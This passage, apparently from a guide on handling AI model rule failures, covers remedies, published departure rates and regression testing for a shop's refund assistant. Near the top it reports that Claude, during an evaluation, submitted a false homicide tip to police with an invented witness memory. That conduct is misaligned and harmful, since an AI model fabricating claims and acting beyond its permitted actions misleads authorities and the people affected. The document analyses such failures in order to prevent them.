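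This failure had two causes. The first was a gap in the task instructions. Anthropic had barred Claude from logging in or opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything, and making destructive submissions. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions." A grader with only that list of prohibitions might have passed the action. The second cause was the model's own bad behavior. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be honest, and inventing a witness's memory is plainly dishonest.

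According to PyTorchKR's summary of the report (2026), Anthropic thinks clearer limits on targets, permitted actions and network access would probably have prevented some of the failures. Because real users give agents vague tasks every day, Anthropic also relies on training and automatic filters. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

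### Choosing a remedy

Once the shop's manager knows the cause, they can change the system, change the rule, or accept the departure rate and publish it.

Changing the system is usually right when the rule is sound and a compliant reply was possible. The change should be in the layer that caused the failure. If an outdated help article leads the assistant to promise refunds, adding "ignore old articles" to the prompt leaves the article in place, and the next model could still use it. If the model itself keeps breaking a clear rule, stronger wording may help, but a check outside the model is more dependable. The shop's software could hold back any reply that gives a refund date unless the order record shows staff approval. This check would sometimes hold back harmless replies, so the manager should count those too.

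The rule needs changing if no reply could have satisfied it, or if it omitted a case that clearly matters, as the instructions in the police-tip test did. Loosening a rule just because the assistant keeps breaking it is harder to justify, since measured compliance would rise without any change in the assistant's behavior.

Accepting the rate can be reasonable when departures cost little and are expensive to fix. At 100 refund conversations a week, the June rate of 3% means about 156 unauthorized promises a year. Honoring them all at $40 each would cost the shop about $6,200, possibly less than the engineering work needed to prevent them. Unsafe replies to people in crisis could not be justified this way. The manager had set the tolerated rate at 1%, so accepting 3% is a new decision that someone with authority over the budget should make openly.

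A published rate needs the same details as any other departure rate, plus the level at which the company will act. Publishing it lets customers and staff know what to expect, but doesn't necessarily remove the company's responsibility. Air Canada had to pay Jake Moffatt even though its website stated the correct policy.

### From a failure to a regression test

A *regression test* checks that a fixed fault has not come back. To build one, the shop saves the failed conversation up to the bad reply, removes the customer's personal details, and stores it with the tool results, the settings and the version of the rule that the assistant broke. The test should also reproduce any special state, such as a long break in the conversation. It should run on the same build that customers use, because a test on a separate server can't detect a fault in the live one.

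Since replies vary, the test also needs a set number of runs and a limit on failures. Suppose the assistant promised a refund in 5% of replays before the fix and does so in 0.5% afterward. The shop could run the conversation 100 times before each release and block the release if the assistant promises a refund in three or more runs. This rule would catch a return to 5% about 88% of the time and wrongly block a release that is still at 0.5% about 1.4% of the time.

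Passing such tests shows that known failures have not returned in the team's saved conversations, but new failures can arise in ways the tests don't cover. Anthropic now tests new deployments for unexpected characters, which should catch another case of Thai text in English answers but would miss a misrouted request that produced an ordinary, grammatical reply. After the May incident, xAI moved to control edits to Grok's prompt, but less than two months later other code reintroduced old instructions.

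Repeated tuning also makes the tests less informative. If the manager keeps rewriting the prompt until all 40 saved conversations pass, the assistant may avoid "I'll refund you" but tell new customers "you'll see the money soon." The manager would need to read a fresh sample of refund conversations to find the new wording and to learn whether the rate among customers has fallen from 3%.
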